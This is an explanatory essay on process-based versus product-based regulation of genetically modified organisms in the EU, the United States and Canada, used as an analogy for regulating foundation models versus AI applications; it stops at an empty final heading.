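# Process-based and product-based GMO regulation as an analogy for AI rules

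## What are process-based and product-based regulation of GMOs?

Lawmakers who write rules for artificial intelligence can regulate foundation models or the applications that companies build on them. A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. An application is a product or service that uses such a model for a particular purpose, such as ranking job applicants. One model can underlie thousands of applications, most of them harmless and a few dangerous.

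Some writers on AI policy compare this decision with an older one about genetically modified organisms (GMOs), which the European Union and the United States made differently. EU law applies special rules to an organism because of the technique that produced it, an approach called process-based regulation. US policy since 1986 has aimed to judge the finished product under laws that already covered food, pesticides and plant pests, which is called product-based regulation. A process trigger is a rule that makes oversight depend on the technique used to make a thing, while a product trigger makes it depend on the characteristics of the finished thing, whatever the technique. The two regimes differ mostly in how an organism comes under oversight, and much less in what officials examine once it has.

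### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often from different species. In the early 1970s researchers learned to cut out a stretch of DNA, splice it into a carrier such as a bacterial plasmid, and put the result into a living cell, which then copies the new DNA along with its own. Breeders had altered crops for millennia by crossing them. In the twentieth century they also began to use mutagenesis, which induces mutations, traditionally at random with radiation or chemicals. But crossing works only between related plants, and a breeder who irradiates seeds cannot choose which genes will change. Recombinant DNA let scientists pick one gene and move it between species that never mate.

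The first warnings came from scientists. The National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology* opens its account with a letter that a group of them wrote in 1973 to the president of the US National Academy of Sciences about the possible hazards. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most experiments could go ahead if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976 and gradually relaxed them over the following decade.

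Containment suited laboratories, but by the early 1980s companies wanted to put engineered microbes and plants into fields and food. Governments had to choose whether to regulate the new products under existing laws on food, drugs and pesticides, as they had done with the products of older breeding methods, or to write a new law about the technique.

### The European directive

The European Community wrote a new law for GMOs in 1990. The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) replaced it and remains in force with amendments. The directive covers the release of GMOs outside containment, whether for field trials or for sale. It defines a GMO as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has been changed in a way that does not occur through mating or natural recombination.

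That definition leaves many cases unclear, and the annexes settle some of them by listing techniques. Annex I A lists techniques that count as genetic modification: inserting recombinant DNA with a virus, plasmid or other carrier; introducing heritable material directly, for example by micro-injection; and fusing cells by methods that do not occur in nature. The list is not exhaustive, so newer techniques can fall under the definition without appearing on it. The same annex also lists techniques that do not count, including in vitro fertilisation and the doubling of a plant's chromosome sets. Annex I B lists mutagenesis and the fusion of cells from plants that could exchange genes through traditional breeding. Organisms made in these ways are GMOs by definition, but the directive exempts them, provided the breeder used no recombinant DNA. According to the preamble, they are exempt because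 breeders have used such techniques conventionally for a long time, with a good safety record.

The process trigger therefore rests on a coarse judgement about risk. Lawmakers treated unfamiliar techniques as a sign of possible danger and familiar ones as a sign of safety. This was in keeping with the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities should act against a serious possible harm before they have full proof of it.

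A developer whose organism falls within the directive must first carry out an environmental risk assessment, case by case. The developer compares the organism with its unmodified parent to identify every characteristic that could cause harm, such as toxicity, invasiveness or a tendency to pass its genes to wild relatives. For each possible harm, the developer estimates how bad the consequences would be if it occurred, then how likely it is, and combines the two estimates to determine the risk. The developer then proposes ways to manage the risks and judges what risk remains overall. The assessment is largely about the product, because it depends on the organism, the intended use and the place of release, although it is the technique used to make the organism that brings it under the procedure.

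For a field trial, the developer sends the assessment and a technical dossier to the national authority, which has 90 days to reply, not counting time spent waiting for further information. The developer may not plant anything until the authority consents in writing. Trials are supposed to proceed in steps, loosening containment and increasing in scale only after earlier steps have gone well.

Selling the organism takes longer because other countries can object. The developer applies in the member state where the product will first go on the market, and the authority there writes an assessment report within 90 days. The European Commission and the other member states then have 60 days to object, and 105 days in all to settle their differences. If an objection stands, the decision goes to an EU committee procedure. A consent is valid throughout the Union for at most ten years, under stated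 conditions of use, and a company that wants to use the organism for a different purpose must file a new notification. The label or an accompanying document must state that the product contains GMOs.

Once the product is on sale, the company must follow a monitoring plan to detect delayed or unforeseen effects, publish the results through the authorities, and report any new information about risks immediately. A member state with new evidence of danger may provisionally restrict or ban the product in its territory. A company selling a variety bred by irradiation has none of these duties under the directive, whatever the variety's traits.

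### The American framework

In June 1986 the White House published the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), which was a policy rather than a statute. An interagency working group formed two years earlier had reviewed existing laws and concluded that they were mostly adequate, although certain microbial products needed extra requirements under powers the agencies already had. The group decided against seeking a new law because existing statutes could protect the public and give companies certainty sooner than a new law could, and because the products of genetic engineering were so varied that a single statute would have cut across the work of several agencies. The White House also had a commercial motive. In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1986), it presented the framework as a way to make an industry in which the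 United States already led more competitive.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy described the result as "a mosaic of existing federal law". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated food, food additives, human drugs, medical devices and animal drugs. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulated plants, plant pests, animal pathogens and veterinary biologics such as vaccines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated microbial pesticides and, under a law on toxic chemicals, many other microorganisms. Where two agencies could regulate the same product, the framework named a lead agency.

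Even in 1986, though, the American system included some rules that depended on the process used to make an organism. USDA required a permit to move or release a "regulated article", meaning a genetically engineered organism containing genetic material from a plant pest. EPA required advance notice of "intergeneric" microorganisms, which were deliberately formed by combining material from different genera. It asked only for an informational report on a microbe that was unengineered and harmless.

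The framework settled which agency was responsible for what, but not how the agencies should use the discretion that their statutes left them. The White House addressed that in a policy statement in the Federal Register (1992). It said that oversight should depend on the characteristics of the organism, the environment that receives it and the type of application, not on the technique used to modify the organism. The statement relied on a 1989 review by the National Research Council, which had found that modified organisms are not inherently riskier than unmodified ones. The council thought that information about the process helps in understanding a product but is a poor guide to how much oversight the product needs. Agencies were to step in only when a risk was "unreasonable", meaning that the value of reducing it exceeds the cost of the oversight.

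Officials applied the principle strictly, even to their own draft. The 1990 version excluded several categories from oversight, including plants and animals from traditional breeding. Several commenters objected that these exclusions were themselves process-based, and officials dropped them from the final Federal Register statement. They reasoned that traditional breeding is usually safe because breeders start from harmless plants and animals, not because crossing is itself a safe technique. If that argument is right, the European exemption for mutagenesis is hard to defend.

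The statement also defended the lack of a biotechnology statute by noting that no single law governs electricity or fire either. It argued that a law on a technology with so many purposes would soon be obsolete or hold back innovation, and would not account for differences in impact between uses.

FDA applied the principle to food in the same year. Its May 1992 policy covers food from any new plant variety, however breeders developed it, as agency staff Maryanski, Flamm and Kahl explain in *FDA's Policy on Foods Derived From New Plant Varieties*. USDA, EPA and FDA still held to the principle in their *Plan for Regulatory Reform under the Coordinated Framework* (2024). But the 1992 statement of the principle could guide the agencies only where Congress had left them discretion. It could not change a statute, and USDA went on basing its permits on plant-pest material.

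### Traits and uses

The label "product-based" is slightly misleading because it covers two different ideas. The 1986 framework called the existing laws "product-specific" because they regulate certain uses, such as foods or pesticides. Such rules are use-based regulation, meaning that they apply according to what a thing is intended or used for. The 1992 statement also emphasized an organism's characteristics, such as whether it is toxic or can survive in the wild.

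Regulating a product by its traits can give a different result from regulating it by its intended use. Under the 1986 scheme, a microbe engineered with genetic material from a disease-causing source in the same genus went to USDA if its maker intended it for farming and to EPA if not, although its traits were the same in both cases. The distinction matters for AI because a rule that depends on what a model can do applies to the foundation model, while a rule that depends on whether an employer uses the system for hiring applies to the application. Supporters of either rule could describe it as product-based.

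### One crop, three methods

Suppose a breeder wants oilseed rape that survives a particular herbicide. Some herbicides kill plants by blocking an enzyme they need to make amino acids, and a plant with a slightly different version of the enzyme survives the spraying. The breeder can insert a gene for a tolerant enzyme from another species, or use a gene-editing tool such as CRISPR to change a few letters at a chosen place in the plant's own gene. The older method is to irradiate a large batch of seeds, spray the seedlings and keep the survivors. If all three plants tolerate the herbicide equally well, the main environmental worries are much the same: the tolerance may spread by pollen to weedy relatives, and farmers may spray more.

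| Method | EU directive, 2001 text | USDA permit category of 1986 | US principle of 1992 | Canada's novel-trait rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted foreign gene | Full procedure | Permit if plant-pest DNA is present | Oversight according to risk | Authorisation |
| Gene editing | Not named in the text | Permit only if plant-pest DNA is present | Oversight according to risk | Authorisation |
| Radiation mutagenesis | Exempt | No permit | Oversight according to risk | Authorisation |

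Gene-edited plants are the hard case for Europe because the directive is older than CRISPR. Annex I B exempts "mutagenesis" without qualification, so a breeder could argue that editing is only a more exact kind of mutagenesis. An opponent could reply that the exemption was for techniques with a long record, and that breeders often use recombinant DNA to deliver the editing tool. A court ruling in 2018 and the reforms of 2026 dealt with this question. An edited plant and an irradiated one may carry the same change in the gene for the enzyme, and the irradiated plant will probably carry many unplanned mutations as well. If the danger is herbicide tolerance, it is hard to see why only one of them should need a permit. The case for the process trigger has to rest on irradiation's longer record of use.

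American regulation follows the 1992 principle only in part. Whether the plant with the inserted gene needs a USDA permit depends on whether the laboratory used DNA from a plant pest to make it. Many laboratories insert genes with the help of *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes plant disease, and a plant that contains its DNA needs a permit. A laboratory that shoots the gene into the cells on metal particles, and uses no pest DNA, can produce a plant with the same tolerance that needs no permit. FDA applies the same food-safety law to all three plants, and EPA regulates the herbicide that farmers spray on them.

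Canada comes closest to a pure product trigger. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Assessment Criteria for Determining Environmental Safety of Plants with Novel Traits* (1994), last revised in May 2026, requires authorisation before anyone releases a plant with a novel trait into the environment. The agency defines this as a plant into which someone has intentionally introduced a trait that is new to the species and could affect the plant's use or its safety for people and the environment. The trait can come from biotechnology, mutagenesis or conventional breeding. Developers first decide for themselves whether their plant meets the definition. Officials then compare it with its ordinary counterparts on five points: weediness, gene flow to related plants, potential to become a plant pest, effects on other species, and effects on biodiversity. One clause treats repeating an approved gene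 insertion the same way as repeating an approved mutation.

The Canadian system still depends partly on technique. Under guidance that the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2023) updated for gene editing, a plant requires authorisation if it has a new and commercially viable herbicide tolerance, or if it contains foreign DNA, whatever the trait. All three herbicide-tolerant plants would therefore require authorisation. If the new trait were trivial, the plant with the inserted gene would still require it, but the other two probably would not.

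### Jasanoff's explanation

Governments in the United States and Europe had much the same scientific evidence but chose different triggers for regulation. The best-known explanation comes from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology policy at Harvard, who first set it out in a 1995 chapter, *Product, process, or programme*. The chapter describes regulation as a kind of social contract about the costs, risks and benefits of a technology. She argues that the United States treated biotechnology as a stream of products, while Britain and the European Community treated it as a process that deserved special attention. Germany, in her account, went further and treated it as a programme, a possible alliance of science, industry and the state that might abuse its power unless strict law restrained it.

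Jasanoff attributes these choices to political culture, which she defines in *In the democracies of DNA* (2005) as the "systematic means by which a political community makes binding collective choices". *Trading Uncertainties* (2008) identifies three parts of it that affect regulation: how a country divides responsibility for innovation between state and market, how its government takes expert advice, and what its citizens expect of official reasoning. Americans tended to leave risk-taking to private companies, and they first heard about the risks from leading molecular biologists, who stressed the precision of the new methods. The British state pays, through the National Health Service, to treat people injured by failed innovations, and its advisers included ecologists, who raised a wider range of uncertainties. German caution was due in part to the Green Party and in large part to the memory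 of past abuses of science.

Jasanoff's account can explain differences within Europe and between technologies better than simpler explanations such as trade protectionism or public ignorance. British policy, for example, was permissive on embryo research while the British public rejected modified crops. But her account is an interpretation of three countries' histories and is hard to refute. When President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, against the American pattern, Jasanoff attributed the decision to the needs of his electoral coalition. She may well be right, but her explanation shows how easily the theory can accommodate an exception. The categories also changed over time, and she notes that the EU moved partly away from its process-based approach of 1990 towards rules for classes of products. Canada, which is not among her three cases, has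 a market economy much like that of the United States, yet its novel-trait rule covers conventionally bred plants that American regulators have mostly left alone. Political culture probably explains the general leaning of each regime better than it explains the wording of the rule that triggers regulation.

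## How did the two approaches work in practice?

In practice, both regimes mixed the two kinds of trigger. European officials examined the finished organism once the technique used to make it had brought it under the directive. For decades, American officials chose which crops to examine partly based on the laboratory technique used to make them.

### Mixed triggers

The main American exception to the 1992 principle was Part 340, a regulation that USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) issued in 1987 under a 1957 law against plant pests. The law predated engineered crops, but Jennifer Kuzma explains in *Regulating Gene-Edited Crops* (2018) that most engineered plants contained DNA from *Agrobacterium* or the cauliflower mosaic virus, both plant pests, so USDA regulated the plants as if they were pests too.

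The plant-pest test in Part 340 is slightly broader than a test for pest DNA. According to USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), it also covers an engineered organism if the recipient of the new DNA is itself a plant pest, or if the head of APHIS has reason to believe that the engineered organism is one. In ordinary cases, though, the test is close to a process trigger, and officials learned little from it about how the plant would behave in a field.

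Developers needed a permit, or a simpler notification, to run field trials. To sell a crop freely, they had to petition USDA and show that the crop posed no plant-pest risk. According to Kuzma, every engineered crop went through this procedure from 1987 to the mid-2000s. When laboratories then began to edit plants without using pest DNA, developers wrote to USDA to ask whether the rules covered these plants, and officials decided without public discussion that they did not. The letters became public in 2010 through a freedom-of-information request. By 2018, dozens of edited crops had grown in American fields without a formal assessment.

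Kuzma, who studies biotechnology policy, argued in a 2016 article that it is inaccurate to describe regulation on either side of the Atlantic as a choice between product and process. Giovanni Tagliabue's *Product, not process!* (2017), which opposes her, quotes the article at length. She argued first that a product's traits depend partly on how it is made. In human gene therapy, for example, newer ways of delivering genes removed the need for potentially harmful viruses. She also noted that USDA asks applicants to describe in detail the molecular biology they used. If technique is irrelevant, she added, regulators should examine either every new plant or none, and she thought the first impractical and the second unwise. She preferred to use both product and process to identify the groups of greatest concern.

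Tagliabue replies with an imagined dialogue in which invented scientists object to real sentences from Kuzma. The scientists say that gene therapy is a medical case and that no plant-breeding technique has proved inherently more dangerous than another. They mention a toxic squash, a celery that caused rashes and the poisonous Lenape potato, all from conventional crossing. Tagliabue's answer to the dilemma is to check every new variety before mass production, whatever its origin. *Scientific mistakes from the agri-food biotech critics*, a 2018 article on the same side, adds that a product trigger need not mean looser rules.

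Tagliabue agrees with Kuzma that existing regulations are often a confused mix, but they disagree about what should replace them. The poisonous potato, which was conventionally bred, is good evidence that technique is a poor guide to harm. But checking every conventional variety would be a huge task, and few governments have shown any interest in doing it. Canada's novel-trait rule partly avoids this problem, because regulators use the novelty of a plant's traits to decide whether it needs a closer look.

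*Plants Developed by New Genetic Modification Techniques*, a 2019 comparison based on the literature and interviews with regulators, found that neither trigger was better overall, and that the exact definitions and how officials applied them mattered more. Countries with product triggers had to examine new kinds of plant one by one to decide whether the rules applied to them, while countries with process triggers needed a ruling or a new law to decide which techniques the rules covered.

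### The 2018 ruling

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on Case C-528/16 on 25 July 2018. Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other associations had challenged a French law that exempted all mutagenesis from the GMO rules. Their concern was a trait, herbicide resistance, and they argued that seed with this trait could harm health and the environment however breeders had produced it. France's Council of State asked the European court how to interpret the EU's GMO directive.

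In *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union based its answer on the technique used. It ruled that the exemption for mutagenesis covers only older methods with a long safety record, and that methods that emerged after 2001 fall under the directive in full. The court reasoned that the newer methods might carry risks like those of inserting a foreign gene, because changing DNA directly can produce the same effects and the new techniques produce varieties at a far higher rate than the old ones. It concluded that exempting them would defeat the directive's purpose and breach the precautionary principle.

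Many plant scientists were dismayed. Stefan Jansson, a Swedish researcher who had grown a gene-edited cabbage, told *Nature*, "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO" (also quoted in EU Law Analysis, 2018). The court's point about speed has some force, because a faster technique can put more unfamiliar varieties into fields even if each one is no more dangerous than a bred variety. Its point about effects is weaker, because irradiation can also produce herbicide tolerance. In a second French case, *Techniques of genetic modification* (2023), the Court of Justice extended the exemption to random mutagenesis on cells in a dish, provided the method had a long safety record in whole plants.

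The ruling was also hard to enforce. If an edited plant has the same DNA sequence as one that arose naturally or through breeding, laboratory tests cannot distinguish them, so an inspector who finds unlabelled seed cannot prove that anyone edited it. In 2021 the European Commission concluded that the GMO rules were unsuitable for such plants, and in 2023 it proposed new ones.

### The EU regulation of 2026

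The European Parliament adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July and, according to the European Commission, will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the existing GMO rules.

The European Parliament and Council's 2026 regulation, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products*, covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis. Targeted mutagenesis changes DNA at chosen places. Cisgenesis inserts DNA that breeders could also have introduced by crossing, including difficult crosses between distant relatives. Plants with DNA from outside this "gene pool" stay under the older rules, as do all edited animals and microbes.

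The regulation divides the plants it covers into two categories. Category 1, or NGT-1, is for plants that could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding, and these escape GMO law. To qualify, a plant must stay within numerical limits:

- A targeted substitution or insertion may involve no more than 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. A deletion may be of any length.
- No more than three of these changes may fall within one protein-coding sequence. Changes in introns (the non-coding stretches inside genes) and in regulatory sequences do not count towards the three.
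- DNA inserted from the gene pool may be of any length if it does not interrupt one of the plant's own genes, or if the resulting combination already occurs in the gene pool.
- The plant may carry no more than 20 changes in total for each set of chromosomes. That works out at 40 for a plant with two sets, and 120 for bread wheat, which has six.

The Commission may revise these limits if it can show that they no longer match what nature or conventional breeding can produce.

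A plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticidal substance cannot be NGT-1, regardless of how many genetic changes it has. Any plant that the regulation covers but that does not qualify as NGT-1 is NGT-2. It still needs a risk assessment, an authorisation and a GMO label, though officials can adjust how much data they require and may waive monitoring. Member states can also ban its cultivation.

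A developer who wants NGT-1 status submits the plant's DNA sequence, a description of the techniques used and a declaration about the intended traits. Officials verify that the plant meets the criteria but do not assess its risks. The plant then goes into a public database and its seed carries a label, but food made from it needs no GMO label. Organic farmers may not use it.

AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) was only partly right to report that Europe had adopted a principle that Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva had long championed. The table applies the new law to four oilseed rape plants.

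| Oilseed rape plant | Treatment from July 2028 | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Irradiated, herbicide-tolerant | Exempt from GMO rules | Technique |
| Edited with one small change, so that its pods hold their seed | Verified as NGT-1, then treated as conventional | Technique, then the size and number of changes |
| Edited with one small change, herbicide-tolerant | NGT-2 authorisation | Technique, then trait |
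| Foreign gene inserted, herbicide-tolerant | Full GMO procedure | Technique and the source of the DNA |

The law therefore mixes the two approaches. The breeding technique still decides whether the law applies, the changes to the DNA usually decide a plant's category, and a trait can override that. The reform changes little for the herbicide-tolerant crop, because an edited plant still needs authorisation and an irradiated one with the same mutation does not. The preamble justifies the exclusion by the danger of resistant weeds and heavier spraying, which it says exists "regardless of the breeding technique". By that reasoning the irradiated plant should need authorisation too, which makes the difference in treatment hard to defend.

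### Counting changes and judging risk

Molecular limits are easy to check, but a short change to DNA can have a large effect. In *Where does the EU-path on new genomic techniques lead us?*, Bohle, Schneider and colleagues (2024), all from Germany's Federal Agency for Nature Conservation, tested the Commission's 2023 proposal on 148 edited plants on their way to market. They set aside 15 plants with foreign DNA and 48 for which they lacked information. Of the remaining 85, they put 80, or 94%, in NGT-1, the category that would require no risk assessment.

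They then looked for hazards among such plants. A more drought-tolerant tree tobacco might spread into places that were once too dry for it. Oilseed rape whose pods hold their seed might pass the trait to wild relatives and hinder their reproduction. They also describe a patented method for changing 20 nucleotides in one of maize's own microRNAs, short molecules that switch genes off. The altered molecule would shut down a vital gene in the European corn borer, a moth whose caterpillars eat maize, and might also harm other insects.

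The final law meets some of these objections. Seven of the 80 plants were herbicide-tolerant, and excluding them from NGT-1 lowers that category's share to about 86%. The maize might now count as NGT-2, depending on whether officials regard a newly designed RNA as a "known" insecticidal substance. *The European Commission's Regulatory Proposal on New Genomic Techniques in Plants* (2025) calculated that, under the draft, a designer could have placed 20 changes almost side by side and so chosen up to 400 nucleotides in a single gene. The final law's limit of three changes per coding sequence reduces this to 60, although the limit does not cover the regulatory sequences that control when a gene is active.

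The same paper objects to how the Commission derived the number 20 from the rate of random mutations in conventional breeding. A breeding programme that produces 20 random mutations might never produce a particular 20 chosen in advance, just as a lottery always has winning numbers but any given ticket is unlikely to win.

In 2024, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) defended the limits in its *Scientific opinion on the ANSES analysis of Annex I*, a reply to the French food safety agency, ANSES. EFSA's experts acknowledged that choosing 20 was a risk-management decision, but considered the number conservative because plants with these kinds and numbers of changes already exist. Counting changes can show that an edited plant has changed no more than a conventional one, but not that it is harmless. Conventional varieties are not always harmless either, and most reach the market without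 an environmental risk assessment. So the critics need to show that editing adds risks that breeding does not. The insecticidal maize is a much better example of such a risk than the oilseed rape, because conventionally bred oilseed rape with the same pods would raise the same worry.

### American rules since 2017

USDA has twice tried to replace Part 340. A January 2017 draft would have screened most edited plants for their potential to become weeds as well as for pest risk. Kuzma thought this sensible, because weediness is one of the few well-documented risks of engineered crops. A herbicide-resistant grass that Scotts Miracle-Gro had developed for golf courses escaped from field trials in Oregon, clogged irrigation ditches and cost the company millions of dollars to remove. Work on the draft stopped under the first Trump administration.

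In May 2020 USDA issued the SECURE rule, its first complete revision of Part 340, which based oversight on the organism's properties instead of the method used to make it. The rule exempted plants with certain small changes that conventional breeders could also have made, much as the EU's NGT-1 category later did. On 2 December 2024, in *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack*, a federal court in California vacated the rule, holding that APHIS had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. The decision restored the earlier regulations, including the 1987 plant-pest test.

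In May 2026, USDA asked the public whether it should keep treating engineered plants and microorganisms differently from conventional ones. It wrote that decades of reviews had found no materially different risks in the engineered ones. It also asked whether its general rules on plant pests, known as Part 330, could replace Part 340. USDA did not propose a new rule in the notice.

Meanwhile, APHIS still uses the restored test. In August, it announced in *USDA Deregulates Corn Engineered for Multiple Herbicide Resistance* (2026) that a Monsanto corn no longer needed permits. The corn resists four herbicides, and some of its tissues resist a fifth. Officials had concluded that it was unlikely to pose a greater plant-pest risk than unmodified corn. Herbicide tolerance is itself a reason to keep an edited plant under review in Europe but not under Part 340, even though American policy is supposed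 to be the one that judges products.

American critics also complain about the number of agencies. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body that Congress created, criticised their overlapping responsibilities in its April 2025 report. *A Call for Congressional Action* (Buchman and Kovak, 2025) builds on the commission's recommendations. It says that two government-wide updates of the 1986 framework made only minor changes, and it asks Congress for a coordination office, a single application portal and exemptions for low-risk products. The paper lists an affiliation with Novonesis, a biotechnology company that would gain from faster approvals. But *Perspectives on Genetically Engineered Microorganisms and Their Regulation in the United States*, a 2024 article that draws on a workshop, describes the long route through different agencies and offices as a major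 hindrance for startups and academic developers as well. Some of this burden comes from regulating products by their use. A crop that makes its own insecticide can involve USDA as a plant, EPA as a pesticide and FDA as food.

### Costs and outcomes

Most of the evidence on costs comes from industry. In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall surveyed six large seed and chemical companies for their trade association, CropLife International, which paid for the work. On average the companies put the cost of bringing a new engineered trait to market at $136 million, of which $35.1 million, about a quarter, was regulatory. They supplied these numbers while they were lobbying for lighter rules. The survey figure also can't be divided between the cost of Europe's trigger and the cost of American review, because companies that sell into a world grain market need approval in several countries.

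The evidence on harm counts against both systems. Tagliabue reports that the European Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects spanning 25 years and concluded that GMOs are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred products. That weakens the case for regulating products based on the process used to make them. But in the United States, farmers' overuse of the herbicides used with herbicide-tolerant crops has bred resistant weeds, some very difficult to remove, and USDA's plant-pest test did little to prevent this.

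American farmers grow engineered crops far more widely than European farmers do. By 2018, more than 90% of American corn, soybean and cotton carried engineered herbicide tolerance, according to Kuzma. European farmers grow only one engineered crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. *Synthetic biology regulation in Europe* counts seven plants approved for sale under the directive, all of them carnations from one company, which may import them only as cut flowers. That count understates Europe's openness because it leaves out crops for food and animal feed, which go through a separate 2003 regulation. The EU has approved many of those crops for import.

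The trigger alone does not explain this difference. European supermarkets began removing engineered ingredients from their own-brand foods in the late 1990s, in response to public opposition. EU law requires labels on GMO food. Since 2015 it has also let member states ban cultivation without showing a new risk, and more than half of them soon did so. Europe also grows much less soybean and cotton than the United States. American shoppers were not especially keen on GM foods either. In figures that Kuzma cites, 46% said they actively avoided them, and sales of food labelled as non-GM rose from $12.9 billion in 2012 to $21.2 billion in 2016. But Congress did not require disclosure until 2016, so for twenty years most Americans had no label showing which foods contained GM ingredients.

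Two potatoes provide better evidence about the trigger because they had the same trait and market. BASF engineered the Amflora potato to make only one of the two kinds of starch, which suits paper mills and other industrial users. As Tagliabue recounts, the dispute over its authorisation involved the Commission, national ministers and campaign groups and lasted 17 years, after which BASF gave up selling it in Europe. Another German company used mutagenesis to produce a potato with the same starch and began mass production without any GMO authorisation. The technique clearly made the difference here, but partly because GMO status required a decision that ministers and campaigners could contest.

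## How is the GMO contrast used in arguments about AI rules?

Few writers on AI policy explicitly compare AI with GMOs, and those who do disagree about the lesson. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, cite Europe's GMO law as a warning against rules for foundation models. Yusoff, in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* (2025), presents Australia's GMO law, which also has a process trigger, as an example for AI regulators to follow.

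### Current laws and bills

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and contains rules of both kinds. One part classifies AI systems by use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems for eight listed areas, among them education and employment. A company that offers a chatbot has one main duty, to tell people they are talking to a machine. The Act does not regulate spam filters and similar systems.

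The other part applies to general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Legislators added it late, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the EU "scrambled" to cover generative models. Every provider must keep technical documentation and publish certain information about the model. If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it further, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk when training the model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). A provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users.

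The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Those for high-risk uses were to follow, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing some of them until as late as August 2028, as part of its Digital Omnibus package.

In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House advised Congress against creating a new federal AI regulator. It preferred to leave AI to existing agencies, much as it had done with biotechnology in 1986. By December, however, members of Congress had made three proposals for a new regulator. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would place it in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

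The MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The administration has also changed its approach since March. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR licence would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.

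### One model, many purposes

All three American proposals, like the second part of the AI Act, regulate the model itself. Wang and colleagues, who work in computer science and law, think this is usually a mistake. They argue that one law can reasonably cover older AI systems, which were each built for one task, such as scoring loan applicants. Most of these systems help someone make decisions about people, so they raise similar worries about fairness and transparency. A foundation model can score loan applicants too, but it can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code. The worry might be unsuitable content in the stories, invented facts in the legal documents and security holes in the code.

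A rule for the model has to ignore these differences between uses. According to Wang and colleagues, the properties that the uses share are mostly technical, such as the model's size and its training compute. Legislators like such properties because they are easy to define and measure, and a law can use them as technical proxies for risk. But a compute threshold may miss a misinformation bot that runs on a small model, and it may catch a harmless climate model that needs a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues concede in a footnote that any precise rule can catch too much or too little, but they object that rules about technology tend to be precise.

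Legislators could try to avoid the problem by testing what a model can do. The paper argues that this would probably not be enough, because test questions are often very different from real work and because later training or different prompts can change how the same model behaves. Testing the model alone also provides little information about the office or hospital where people will use it.

The last step of the argument concerns evasion. If a law depends on a technique, companies have a reason to find another that produces the same result. Wang and colleagues use the GMO example here, in a single paragraph. They write that European law targeted recombinant DNA, and that seed producers responded by turning to radiation and chemicals, which may be just as risky or more so. They conclude that regulators should generally regulate applications and their consequences.

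### Did European law drive breeders to mutagenesis?

The example comes from *Perverse Innovation* (2015) by Dan Burk, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine. Burk described seed companies that used mutagenesis to produce traits such as herbicide tolerance because engineered crops faced strict rules and wary shoppers in Europe. He called this innovation "perverse" because the companies used their ingenuity to avoid the law and might have made the crops more dangerous by doing so. He noted that some mutant crops had come off the market because their natural toxins had increased. *Dan Burk on Perverse Innovation* (2016), a Written Description blog post on the later article, also says that mutagenesis has been used to get around the EU's limits.

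The history of plant breeding only partly supports this account. Breeders began to irradiate seeds in the late 1920s, about sixty years before the first European directive. Golden Promise, a barley that Scottish distillers relied on for years from the 1960s, came from irradiated seed. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *Tales of Woe*, which argues for product triggers, lists mutagenesis among the "traditional techniques" that early American guidelines on recombinant DNA did not cover. Europe also exempted mutagenesis deliberately, so a breeder who irradiates seeds is hardly using a loophole in the usual sense. Companies sold mutant crops outside Europe as well. Clearfield rice, which came from chemical mutagenesis and tolerates a BASF herbicide, went on sale in the United States in 2002.

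The law may still have made mutagenesis more attractive. BASF waited more than a decade for approval of its engineered starch potato, while a rival's mutant version needed no GMO authorisation. But neither Burk's essay nor the paper by Wang and colleagues gives figures for how many breeders switched to mutagenesis. In 2018 the Court of Justice brought newer forms of mutagenesis under the directive, which showed that authorities can limit an exemption.

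The GMO case is therefore weak evidence that technical rules cause evasion, but good evidence that they cover too little. The directive does not regulate an irradiated plant with the same herbicide tolerance as an engineered one, and this gap would exist even if no breeder had ever changed methods because of the law.

Burk also concluded from his example that trying to close every loophole was probably futile, and suggested that regulators design some loopholes to encourage useful inventions. Patent law similarly lets a competitor "invent around" a patent by finding a new way to do the same job. But under the doctrine of equivalents, replacing part of a patented invention with a known substitute still infringes. Burk proposed a similar test for other regulation, so that only real innovation would escape the rules. Irradiation, by then decades old, would probably fail the test. The test suits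 safety law less well, because an innovative way to train an equally dangerous model with less compute would pass.

### When a technical proxy is justified

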